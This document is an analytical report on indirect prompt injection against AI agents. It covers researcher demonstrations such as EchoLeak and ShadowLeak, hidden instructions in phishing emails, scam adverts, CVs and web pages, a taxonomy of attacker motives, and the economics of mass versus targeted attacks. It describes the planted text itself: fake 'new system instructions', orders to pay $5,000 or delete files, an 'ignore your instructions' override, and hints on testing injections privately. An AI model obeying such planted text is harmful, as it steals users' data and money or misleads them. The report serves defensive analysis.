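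Some attackers want the agent to take an action rather than leak data. In the Gemini study, the user asked about upcoming events and then thanked the assistant, which then turned on the boiler, opened the windows or started a Zoom call that filmed the user. Google listed stronger user confirmation for sensitive actions among its fixes.

A confirmation or warning only helps if it comes before the agent acts. Manus recognised Salt Labs' first hidden instruction as malicious and told the user, although the researchers say it had already begun to treat the email as instructions. Salt Labs then disguised the instruction, and Manus ran it before warning the user. This showed that a stranger could run code in the agent's environment, but Salt Labs used harmless test code and did not steal anything.

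The attacker may also get little of value. An EchoLeak-style attack steals whatever Copilot has gathered to answer the victim's question, and if the victim asked about the canteen menu, that data is not worth selling.

### What the severity ratings measure

Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on the standard scale for software flaws, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings classify it as a flaw that an outsider can exploit over a network without an account. They don't measure how often attackers exploit it.

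Nassi and colleagues built their own scale by adapting a standard from the car industry. They score six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores meaning an easier attack. Most of their attacks need a laptop (3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2), no particular moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a common request from the user (2). The likelihood score is the average:

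(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The researchers combine likelihood with the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage, and conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk.

None of the six factors measures the compliance rate or whether an attacker would want to open a stranger's windows, so "very likely" on this scale means easy to attempt. The rating is also close to the boundary. An attack that depends on a rarer user request, such as one about recent documents, gets only 1 point for user involvement, which lowers the average to 2.33 and the rating to "likely".

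The researchers recorded videos of the attacks working on the live product, so Google understates them by calling them "theoretical" in its statement on the study. However, the researchers ran the attacks only on their own accounts. They estimate that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

### A phishing email written for two readers

In October 2026, Barracuda, a company that sells email protection, described a real attack campaign. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge senders by reputation. For the human reader, it carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware.

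The same email contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the recipient ignored the message, the assistant might still describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox, leading the recipient back to the attachment. This avoids the hardest part of the attacks above, because the assistant does not have to send anything out or have any privilege beyond writing a summary, and the recipient does the damage by opening the attachment.

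Barracuda gave another example, an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, and an employee who followed the summary might pay the attacker. Arntz points out that the fraudulent request would reach the employee as a recommendation from a tool they trust. In another example, a job applicant's CV contained hidden instructions for a screening tool to score the candidate 10 out of 10.

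Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Arntz reports that any assistant followed the instructions or that anyone lost money. It is unclear whether the campaign was targeted, because an email that appears to come from the recipient's own mailbox can look internal at any organisation, so the sender may have mailed it in bulk.

Other reports also suggest that criminals are interested. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. IEEE Spectrum writes that emails "increasingly" carry hidden prompts, and takes an example from an executive at Proofpoint, another security vendor. Confirming an increase would require counting such emails in the same mail stream over time.

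### How many confirmed victims there are

As of October 2026, public accounts of attacks through a private inbox or document name no confirmed victim, though a little-noticed incident report could describe one. The closest thing to a count is in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, published in May 2026 by Darktrace, which sells email security. It puts the number of attested victims of prompt injection of any kind at "une poignée" (a handful), so the number attacked through their own inbox may be smaller.

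The four demonstrations do not add to the count of real attacks. Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers, so "real-world" in the full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper refers to a product in use, not to a theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says ShadowLeak "was not evidence of a public victim campaign". The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, says the flaw could have led to harm, though anyone who counted incidents by their headlines would probably include it.

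In similar cases, the attacker got in a different way. The attacker who planted instructions in the title of a GitHub issue got a real coding agent to run code, but through a public page. In 2026, Spain's data protection agency announced the first data breach by an AI agent reported to it. According to ITPro's *Spain says it has seen first AI agent hack*, the hackers logged into a system and ran their own agent inside it. They did not hijack a victim's assistant.

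### Why so few cases would come to light

Nobody can crawl private mailboxes, and each organisation involved sees only part of an attack. The mail provider sees the message but not what the assistant did with it. A security vendor sees only its customers' mail. The company that runs the assistant sees what the assistant did, but may not be able to tell a planted instruction from a genuine request by the user. The victim's employer sees traffic on its own network, but this did not help in ShadowLeak because the data left from OpenAI's servers, not the victim's computer.

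The victim may see no sign of the attack. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, and Deep Research displayed nothing when it sent the data. If their details are later used in a fraud, victims have little reason to suspect a message they never opened. Regulators also depend on victims for information, and everything the Spanish agency knew about its case came from the organisation the hackers attacked.

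Vendors also fix these flaws on their own servers. This protects everyone at once, but customers have no patch to install and nothing to prompt them to check their records. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025 without telling Radware, and acknowledged the flaw on 3 September. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* then confirmed the fix. When a vendor reports no exploitation, outsiders have to rely on its word because it holds most of the logs.

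These gaps could hide many successful attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that victims notice 10% of successful attacks, somebody traces 20% of those to a planted instruction, and somebody publishes 25% of the traced cases. Then 200 successful attacks would produce one published case (200 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25). At these rates, the absence of named victims would be consistent with dozens of successful attacks or with none.

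It fits less well with many thousands. Large-scale theft leaves traces even when nobody understands the method, such as customers complaining to their banks or companies finding that they have paid the wrong supplier. Investigators who looked into enough of these losses would probably trace some to a planted email.

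## What do the attackers want, and what harm does each motive lead to?

People plant instructions for AI agents to amuse themselves, keep AI crawlers off their sites, promote something, pass an automated check, steal money, steal data, cause damage or spy. The motive largely determines where they put the instructions, what the agent must be allowed to do for the attack to work, and who is harmed. On the open web, most of these instructions come from people who want to play pranks on AI systems or keep them away, and theft is rare.

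### How researchers sort the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues labelled their 15,387 instructions by apparent objective. Some instructions have more than one label.

| Objective | Instructions | Hosts | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Demands for random, repeated or endless text (8,469) |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Bans on reusing personal information (2,141) |
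| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Requests that any AI include a set word in its reply (2,499) |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | "Ignore your instructions", then an unrelated task |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Promotion of content or a product (1,040) |
| Seeking data | 13 | 10 | Requests for the system prompt (9) |

The label counts add up to 20,249, so the rows aren't shares of a whole. The list also has no category for stealing money, perhaps because a thief who presents a payment as a routine step doesn't need the phrases the researchers searched for.

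Google used six categories: harmless pranks, helpful guidance, search engine promotion, deterring AI agents, data theft, and destruction. It calls only the last two malicious. "Helpful guidance" covers site owners who ask AI summaries to include relevant context for their readers. Google considers this benign but notes that the same method could add misinformation or send readers to another site.

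Unit 42 ranks instructions by severity:

- **Low:** nonsense output, harmless attempts to stop scraping, and requests that waste a little computing time.
- **Medium:** attempts to bias a decision that doesn't directly involve money, such as a hiring recommendation.
- **High:** scams, phishing and payments that the user did not authorise.
- **Critical:** destroying data, leaking secrets or crashing the system that runs the agent.

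These ratings assume the attack succeeds. Unit 42 says it rates intent because defenders seldom see which attacks work. A joke that tells agents to delete their databases is therefore rated critical, even if no agent that reads it has a database.

Unit 42 also gives two figures for attempts to get past AI content moderation, 9.5% of detections in its text and 5.5% in its chart. The 9.5% figure is probably right, because using it brings the chart's total to 99.5%, compared with 95.5% using the lower figure.

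### A map from motive to harm

| Motive | Usual placement | Agents it suits | Privilege it needs | Who is hurt | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | Blogs, online profiles | Any that summarise pages or write messages | Writing text | The agent's user, slightly | A LinkedIn profile made a recruiter's AI write in Old English |
| Keeping AI crawlers off | Site-wide headers and page code | Crawlers and scrapers | Reading pages | Crawler operators, and readers who wanted a summary | A link led AI readers to a page that never finishes loading |
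| Promotion | Business websites, links that open an assistant | Search and shopping assistants | Recommending, or saving memories | Users who get biased advice, and competitors | 31 companies tried to plant favourable memories |
| Passing an automated check | The advert, CV or paper itself | Screening and moderation tools | Approving or scoring | People who rely on the check, and honest rivals | A scam advert addressed an AI ad reviewer |
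| Theft of money | Fake product pages, emails | Agents that can pay | Spending | The user or their employer | Hidden text told agents to send $5,000 |
| Theft of data | Emails, shared documents | Assistants connected to mail or files | Reading private data and sending it out | The user, their employer, and people named in the data | Researchers' demonstrations, such as ShadowLeak |
| Sabotage | Page code, technical documents | Coding agents, agents with database access | Deleting or changing things | The organisation that owns the data | Hidden text told agents to delete a database |
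| Espionage | Emails, documents, sites the target visits | One chosen person's assistant | Reading private data, ideally for a long time | The target and their contacts | None in the web scans |

Most of these cases are attempts. The clearest successes in the table are a prank and the researchers' demonstrations.

### Pranks and defences against crawlers

Pranksters on LinkedIn have shown that planted instructions work on real systems. *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam* (Tom's Hardware) describes a software developer whose profile told any AI to address them as "My Lord" and write in the English of the year 900. A recruiter then sent them a message in Old English that used the greeting. The Daily Dot reports that another user hid a request for a flan recipe in their profile, and a recruiter's AI tool included a recipe in its email.

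Both pranksters could see that their instructions had worked because the recruiters' tools read their profiles and wrote back to them. The only harm was some embarrassment for the recruiters. But because the tools could send email, a stranger's text led to an action outside the conversation.

Site owners use several methods to keep AI away. Khodayari and colleagues found notices forbidding AI systems to reuse personal information on 1,501 hosts and copyright notices on 357. Other sites plant a test in forums, sign-up pages and forms, such as a request that any AI include a certain word in its reply. Some employers use these tests to catch applicants who have an agent fill in the application. A few sites tell the agent to contact a particular address, so that the contact reveals its visit.

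Google found a harsher version, in which the text lures AI readers to a separate page that sends text endlessly. Google suggests the aim is to waste the AI's resources or make it time out.

An owner who is only protecting content may cause more disruption than a thief, because many owners apparently protect their content by telling AI systems to produce useless output. Of the 2,042 hosts in Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 1,864 carried disruptive instructions and 1,795 carried instructions to protect data, so at least 1,617 carried both. One template accounts for 1,018 hosts, which may belong to a single operator, but even without them, at least 599 of the remaining 1,024 carried both.

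The two kinds of attacker also want different things from the agent. A thief needs it to keep working normally, because a user will notice if their assistant starts printing random numbers. A site owner who wants to drive crawlers away gains from breaking them, and can put the instruction on every page. This can also affect ordinary readers, whose assistants may refuse to summarise a page or return nonsense, although the low compliance rates in the summarisation tests suggest this seldom happens.

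### Promotion

Some businesses write instructions that tell AI systems to recommend them. Unit 42 reported that one spa's website contained hidden text telling AI systems to write only favourable reviews and to claim advantages over competitors. Google found one elaborate instruction that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Khodayari and colleagues found 502 demands for positive reviews on 85 hosts. They also found 542 demands that the AI cite the page as a source, all on two hosts.

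In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a more lasting form of promotion, which uses the notes many assistants keep about their users. Some companies had added "Summarize with AI" buttons to their websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Several requests promoted health or financial sites, and the most aggressive ones put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Free software lets any site add such a button.

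The link enters the text as if the user had typed it, so the agent has more reason to obey it than if the same words appeared on a website. This differs slightly from prompt injection, in which the agent comes across the text while reading a page. The user has to click the link, but agrees only to a summary.

Microsoft gives a fictional example in which a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog, and weeks later the assistant strongly recommends the same company for a large contract. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked the real buttons or how often an assistant saved the instruction. It says the effect varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft sells the email security product whose data it used, but other researchers could check the requests because they are in the links themselves.

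A company that plants a promotional memory only to win customers could also make a thief's job easier. Many of the promoted sites have comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust the whole site may give extra weight to an instruction a stranger posts there.

### Passing an automated check

Organisations use AI to screen adverts, job applications and other submissions. Submitters have a reason to influence the result, and they do not need to find an agent to attack, because the organisation will run one on whatever it receives.

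The most elaborate example is a scam advert that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. In hidden text, the attacker told an AI ad reviewer that new system instructions had replaced the old ones and that a compliance team had already approved the advert. The attacker repeated this message in many forms, including several languages, encoded text and words split across different parts of the page, so one version might get through even if a filter blocked most of them. The attacker seems to have worked through these methods systematically, since the page's code labelled each one.

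The reviewing agent needs only the ability to approve an advert to cause harm here, not access to money or private data. No confirmed case is known, but if the trick worked, the victims would be people who trust the platform that showed the advert and pay for the glasses.

Job applicants use the same method on screening software. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions promoting a job candidate in web pages across 23 hosts. Applicants send CVs directly to employers, so this count is weak evidence of how many CVs contain such text. One personal website in Unit 42's collection served two motives, telling AI systems to rate its owner as extremely qualified while refusing access to other AI agents.

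In 2025, hidden instructions of this kind turned up in academic papers, aimed at reviewers who ask a chatbot to assess a manuscript. Unit 42 mentions these papers among the low-impact cases that preceded its own findings. A demand for praise helps the author, even if the author claims it was a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. A request to include an unusual word would catch those reviewers just as well.

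Unit 42 rates attempts to manipulate hiring as medium severity because they are not direct theft, but they can still seriously harm an individual. If an employer interviews five people and one of them got in through a hidden instruction, the applicant who would have had that place loses a chance at the job and will probably never find out why.

### Stealing money

Unit 42 and Sewani both describe a hidden comment that tells an agent to open a PayPal link, send $5,000 and confirm the payment. Unit 42 found it on two websites. An agent would need access to a PayPal account with enough money, and permission to pay without asking the user. Neither source reports that any agent made the payment.

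Sewani takes the exact amount and step-by-step directions as evidence that the text was ready for use, not a test. The payment link has the same name as one of the two websites, which would be an odd choice for a thief who wanted to avoid being traced. Whoever wrote the text may have been joking or careless. Either way, the user would lose $5,000 if an agent paid.

The evidence of an organised operation is stronger for the fake programming library that asked agents for a $3 licence fee. Zscaler traced that site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linking to a similar site with instructions for AI agents. One of these sites, which Unit 42 had reported separately, sold running shoes and used hidden text to tell agents to buy a $45 pair immediately. Judging by their names, other projects were meant for agents that book restaurants, apply for visas or look for images.

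The operator chose tasks that people might give an agent, so a payment request would not seem strange. The fake library also showed its payment page to human programmers, and issued a worthless licence key after a cryptocurrency payment. The operator could therefore earn money even if every agent refused to pay.

The largest loss on record is a borderline case. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes an attacker who posted a Morse code message on the social network X that tricked two AI systems, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring $150,000 to $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens from a wallet. According to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database, the attacker exploited Grok's link with Bankrbot, an automated trading bot.

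The attacker in that case addressed the bots directly instead of waiting for them to come across a page. That makes the attacker more like a malicious user, though the stolen money came from someone else's wallet. A theft like this can happen when an AI system that answers strangers can also spend money, but the case is not evidence that text planted on a website would have worked.

### Stealing data, sabotage and espionage

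Only 13 instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection asked for data, nine for the agent's system prompt and four for secrets. A system prompt might help an attacker plan another attack but usually isn't worth much by itself. Google also found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website author's experiment.

Open web pages are a poor place to steal data because an attacker there, unlike the researchers who attacked inboxes, does not know whose agent will visit, what private information it can reach, or how to get that information out.

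Instructions to destroy things are more common. Khodayari and colleagues counted 157 with destructive commands, on 24 hosts. They would work only on an agent, such as a coding assistant, that can run commands on a computer or change a database without anyone's approval. Google found a page with instructions for assistants to delete every file on the user's machine, but thought the attack unlikely to succeed.

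Some people use destructive commands to keep crawlers away. One page in Unit 42's collection told AI systems to stop scraping it, and included a command to delete the whole file system and another that copies itself until the computer crashes. Unit 42 rates this as critical, although the page's author may only have wanted the scraping to stop.

A saboteur who wants to harm a particular company has a harder job, because they must get text in front of an agent with access to that company's systems, for example by planting it in technical documentation that the company's programmers use. An attacker could also do damage without deleting anything, by making an agent change a few figures in a report, which the company might not notice for months.

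Spies also steal data, but they want information about a particular person or organisation and may have no plan to sell it. They would benefit from giving an assistant a false memory that makes it keep leaking information, and would have good reason to remove the planted text once it had worked. Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Unit 42 report no espionage cases. This is weak evidence that none exist, because a spy would be more likely to use an email or a shared document than a public page, or to show the text only to the target's agent.

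### What the wording can't settle

Researchers can usually judge motive only from the planted text, and people with different motives can write the same words. Sewani describes a page that told AI assistants not to analyse its code, not to reveal "the flag", and to send over a secret API key (a password that software uses to access a service). He classes it as an attempt to steal credentials. But in hacking competitions, a flag is the hidden text that players must find to solve a puzzle, so the page's author may have been trying to stop players from having an AI solve it for them.

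Another page in Sewani's collection contained text that imitated a secret control code, apparently to make an assistant refuse to answer. Its author had labelled it "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label may be meant to make the text look harmless to anyone inspecting the code, but it seems at least as likely that a website administrator wrote it as a joke.

An attempt at theft can also look like promotion. Zscaler studied a website that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The site told AI systems to treat it as the official one and rank it first in searches. Many ordinary businesses make similar claims in the text they write for AI systems, but a user who followed this recommendation would have reached an impostor's site and might have lost their savings.

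A donation request is harder to classify, because the same request shown to a human visitor would be ordinary fundraising. Unit 42 found a 3D model site whose page data directed AI agents to a payment link, and classed it as an attempted unauthorised transaction. The request becomes a problem if an agent donates without asking its user, which depends as much on the agent's permissions as on the site owner's intentions.

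The wording is therefore only a rough indication of motive, and an even weaker one of effect. Researchers can learn more from its context, such as who runs the site, where a payment would go, and whether the same person runs similar sites. Zscaler linked ten projects to one account, which is much stronger evidence of intent than any sentence on those pages.

### Harm to people who use no agent

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests shopping agents against instructions planted in reviews and ratings, and sorts the harm by whether it falls on the user, the sellers or the platform. Attacks that harm the platform usually harm users or sellers too. For example, an agent that leaks a user's delivery address harms the user and breaks the platform's rules about who may see that address.

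Attacks on agents can harm sellers who don't use an agent themselves. If a planted review steers shopping agents away from a brand of kettle, its maker loses sales and has no record of the conversations in which it happened. The shopper may be happy with the kettle they bought instead and see no reason to complain.

Attacks outside shopping can also harm people other than the agent's user. Honest job applicants and authors lose out to rivals who cheat an automated check. People lose money to scam adverts that somebody else's agent approved. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, the stolen name and address belonged to an employee mentioned in an email, who may never have used an AI assistant.

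These people can do little to protect themselves. A user can choose a safer assistant or limit its privileges, but a job applicant cannot choose the employer's screening software. The organisation running the agent may also have less reason to fix the problem, because part of the harm falls on someone else. For example, an employer may never notice that it interviewed a slightly worse candidate.

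### Which motives need a chosen victim

Pranks, defences against crawlers, crude sabotage, petty theft and most promotion are untargeted, because any agent that reads the text serves the attacker's purpose. A site owner usually wants to keep out all crawlers, and a spa wants every assistant to praise it. A thief who asks for a $3 licence fee needs to know nothing about the programmer, because the request is equally plausible to any programmer's agent.

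Attempts to pass an automated check fall between untargeted and targeted. The attacker sends the text to a particular organisation, but as part of an ordinary application or advert, and can send the same text to others. Knowing which screening software the organisation uses helps, though applicants who write "rate this candidate highly" seem to do without that knowledge.

Large thefts would usually require targeting. Few agents can send a stranger $5,000 without asking for approval, but a company's finance department may pay invoices of that size every day. An attacker exploiting this has to know who the company's suppliers are and what a normal invoice looks like. Data theft generally requires similar knowledge, as the inbox attacks showed. Espionage by definition has a chosen target, which may be a group. Sabotage of a particular company also requires a route to an agent that company uses.

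## When does it pay to plant instructions widely, and when to pick one victim?

A thief who plants instructions on the open web spends almost nothing to reach each extra agent, but few agents comply and banks can reverse many of the payments. A thief who picks one victim is more likely to succeed but must do new research and writing each time, so the victim has to be worth a lot. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, analyzed this trade-off for older crimes such as phishing. Most of his reasoning applies to AI agents, except that many agents run on the same few models, and an agent can do some of the thief's work.

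### Cheap reach and expensive attention

Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most people can't be facing the attacker security researchers often imagine, who tries every method until one works. Even if there were two million criminals, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, the two billion people then online would outnumber them 1,000 to 1. He concludes that most people, even those with weak defences, escape because nobody finds it worthwhile to attack them.

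Whether an attack is worthwhile depends partly on how its cost grows. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, Herley calls an attack scalable when

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Doubling the number of people in an untargeted attack adds very little to its cost. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, which covers a talk by Herley, sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million once the attacker has the infrastructure. The cost of a targeted attack is proportional to the number of people attacked, because the attacker spends time on each one.

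Text planted on a web page is scalable, since the attacker writes it once and does no extra work when another agent reads it. An email that mentions a finance director's real supplier is targeted and takes work for each victim, though AI tools may be reducing that work.

A criminal who wants money also needs

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attack and C is the cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning whatever the attacker gets into money. Many attacks that would work fail this test. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would bring in.

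### Why a targeted attacker needs rich, recognisable victims

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) compares what untargeted and targeted attackers earn. Each earns N × Y × V, where N is the number of people reached, Y is the share who fall for the attack, and V is the average amount taken from each victim.

Herley uses a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost about $2,800. For the same money, a targeted attacker who spent an hour on each person at the minimum wage could reach 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people, so the targeted attacker needs a higher success rate, richer victims or both to bring in as much.

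In one experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a tailored one, only 4.5 times as many. Real spam does much worse than that generic email, and one pharmaceutical campaign had about one success per 12 million emails. Herley concedes that a skilled targeted attacker might make up for higher costs through success rate alone. But he thinks attackers shouldn't count on this, because mass attackers sell so many stolen goods that prices fall, while the targeted attacker's costs stay the same.

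Targeting specific victims makes more sense than planting instructions widely when a few people are worth far more than average and the attacker can tell who they are. If everyone were worth the same, or if the attacker could not tell rich from poor, choosing victims would be no better than picking them at random.

An AI agent's value to an attacker depends on what it can reach and move, which is hard to see from outside. An attacker may find the finance director's name on a company's website, but not whether the director's AI assistant can pay invoices without approval. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley similarly notes that attacking the people on the Forbes list of the richest is no sure way to get their money.

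### How good the signs must be

A targeted attacker chooses victims using signs they can observe, such as a job title or an employer. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would work on them and the attacker could turn it into money at a profit. Suppose a fraction d of the population is viable and the attacker can only afford to continue if at least a fraction T of attacks pay. The sign must then satisfy

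tp / fp ≥ T / d

where tp is the share of viable targets who show the sign, and fp is the share of everyone else who shows it.

If one person in 10,000 is a viable target (d = 0.0001) and one attack in 20 has to be profitable (T = 0.05), then T / d is 500. The sign must be 500 times as common among viable targets as among other people.

In a population of a million, 100 people would be viable. Suppose half of them show the sign, along with 0.1% of everyone else. The attacker would attack 50 viable people and about 1,000 others, and succeed about once in 21 attempts. This is slightly below the formula's one in 20 because the formula is an approximation that is most accurate when T and d are both small.

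Few signs are this good. Herley compares the attacker's problem with medical testing, where researchers have decades of work and millions of cases to learn from. A mammogram is positive for about 94% of women with breast cancer and 6.5% of women without it, so a positive result is about 14.5 times as likely for a woman who has the disease.

An attacker who combined three unrelated signs, each eight times as common among viable people as among others, would get a ratio of 512. But if 80% of viable people showed each sign, only about half would show all three, and the attacker would miss the rest. Signs about AI agents are also likely to overlap. A company that advertises for staff who know Microsoft 365 Copilot probably uses Microsoft 365 for email too, so the attacker learns little from the second fact.

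The problem gets worse when viable targets are rarer. If one person in 100,000 is viable and one attack in ten must pay, the ratio has to be 10,000. In Herley's plotted example, an attacker who insisted on that ratio would attack fewer than 1% of the viable people. The rest would escape because the attacker could not tell them apart from people who would yield nothing.

Attackers could learn from past victims which signs mark a target worth attacking, but they need good signs to find those victims. This may be a particular obstacle with AI agents, since public records contain no confirmed victim of an inbox attack. A thief starting today would have little to learn from except researchers' demonstrations, which don't show whose agents can pay.

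### Getting the money out

Even an attacker who gains control of an account may not be able to keep the money. Herley thinks this is the main reason many technically possible attacks don't happen. He and Dinei Florêncio, also at Microsoft, studied the problem for stolen bank passwords.

In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) start from Regulation E, a US rule that limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers to $50 if they report them promptly. Most banks refund the full loss. If customers could easily make transfers that nobody could reverse or trace, a dishonest customer could send money to themselves, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks therefore have to be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password, or require more proof of identity for transfers they can't reverse.

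A thief with a stolen password can therefore move money but can't be sure of keeping it. The usual solution is a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money and forwards it, often believing this is a real job. Suppose the thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 abroad by a wire transfer the bank cannot reverse. When the victim reports the theft, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule. This leaves the mule $8,100 in debt, so the thief's money has in effect come from the mule.

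Each mule lasts for only one or two transfers before banks notice. Florêncio and Herley quote a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each mule. They think this shortage of mules explains why criminals offer logins so cheaply. In one case, logins to accounts holding $10 million were on sale for $500. But these are asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley know of no published report of an observed sale.

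Phishers' choice of targets also suggests that getting money out is the hard part. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley report that about 40% of phishing sites in 2007 imitated PayPal, which handled $12 billion of payments that year. Fewer than 1% imitated any of the four largest US investment firms, although Fidelity alone managed $1.3 trillion. Fidelity's customers logged in with just a username and password, so its login was no better protected. But people use PayPal to send money to strangers, which makes it easier to take money out without attracting attention.

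These findings are from 2007 to 2011 and cover US consumers, and businesses may be easier to rob. In the blog post *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, jabenninghoff (2012) reports an objection by Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime, that the main victims are small and mid-size businesses, whose owners are liable. Even so, in five thefts from businesses totalling about $5 million, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million. Florêncio and Herley, who list these cases, chose them to show that reversal works, so the usual share may be lower.

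The same difficulty applies to a hijacked agent. If the agent pays by card or bank transfer, the user can dispute the payment. If it pays in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse the transfer, which may be why both the fake software library that Zscaler studied and the theft from the Grok-linked wallet involved cryptocurrency. But far fewer agents can spend cryptocurrency than can use a payment card.

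### The two attacks with invented numbers

The figures below are invented to show how the pieces fit together. They are not estimates of real attacks.

| | Planting widely | Picking one victim |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000 in total | $500 per victim |
| Agents reached | 100,000 | 1 |
| Compliance rate | 0.6% | 10% |
| Complying agents that can pay | 5% | All |
| Share of payments the thief keeps | 10% | 50% |
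| Size of each payment | $200 | V |
| Expected gain | $600 | 0.05 × V |
| Breaks even when | Compliance reaches 1% | V reaches $10,000 |

For wide planting, the expected gain is the number of agents, N, times the compliance rate, c, the share that can pay, p, the share of payments the thief keeps, k, and the size of each payment, v. At 0.6% compliance:

100,000 × 0.006 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $200 = $600

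Six hundred agents comply, 30 of them can pay, and the thief keeps three payments. This is $400 less than the attack cost. The break-even compliance rate is the cost, F, divided by everything else:

c = F ÷ (N × p × k × v) = $1,000 ÷ (100,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $200) = 1%

The closed models that Khodayari and colleagues tested complied 0.6% of the time overall and about 2.5% of the time on plain text. At 2.5%, the thief would earn $2,500. The models were just summarising pages, so these rates show only that the break-even point is within a plausible range.

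Deployers and banks can raise the break-even compliance rate without making the model more resistant. If requiring users to confirm payments cuts the share of agents that can pay from 5% to 1%, the break-even rate rises from 1% to 5%. If instead banks reverse more payments, so that the thief keeps 5% of the money rather than 10%, the rate doubles to 2%.

For the targeted attack, the break-even value is the cost divided by the chance of success:

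V = $500 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) = $10,000

The thief might keep half of such payments because a false supplier invoice looks like normal business and the company may not notice for weeks. The calculation also assumes that the thief has found a victim whose agent reads the message and can pay. If only one chosen victim in three has such an agent, and the thief can't tell which, the break-even value rises to $30,000.

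Herley's target-selection condition applies here. A $500 attack that wins $10,000 has to succeed once in 20 attempts to break even, so T is 1/20. If one person in 10,000 is viable, the thief needs a sign that is 500 times as common among viable people as in the whole population. A thief who attacked people at random would spend about $5 million for each success.

Wide planting avoids the selection problem because each miss costs so little. Herley shows that attacking everyone is profitable if

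d > C / (G + C)

where C is the cost of a failed attack and G is the net gain from a successful one. If 1% of people are viable, a success has to earn 99 times the cost of a failure. In the wide example, reaching one agent costs one cent and a kept payment is worth $200, so one agent in 20,000 has to yield a payment. That is the same break-even point as 1% compliance (0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1/20,000).

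An attacker with a small budget also risks getting nothing. At break-even, the wide attack brings in five kept payments on average, and if agents behave independently there is less than a 1% chance of getting none. Twenty targeted attacks at $500 each would cost $10,000 and succeed once on average, but there is a 36% chance that all 20 would fail. Herley gives a more extreme case, a $20 attack that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker with $10,000 would have about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim.

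### When many agents run on the same model

Herley's theory gives a reason to expect that people are safer when they are vulnerable to different attacks. In his example, an attacker can profitably find 34% of viable victims when all of them are vulnerable to the same attack, but only about 2% when the same victims are split into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different attack. The attacker then has to find 20 small groups instead of one large one.

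AI agents may reduce that variety, because millions of people with different habits and employers may use assistants that run on a few companies' models. A planted instruction that works on one copy of a model may work on the others too, so people who would have fallen for different tricks could share a weakness.

This changes how to read a compliance rate. A 1% rate could mean that every agent has a 1% chance of complying with any instruction. It could also mean that one instruction in 40 works every time on a model that runs 40% of agents, and that all the others fail (1/40 × 40% = 1%). In the second case, a thief who plants one instruction at random will usually earn nothing. But the thief can open an account, try 40 instructions on a private page, and plant only the one that works. Using the other numbers in the example, that instruction would bring in:

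40,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $200 = $40,000

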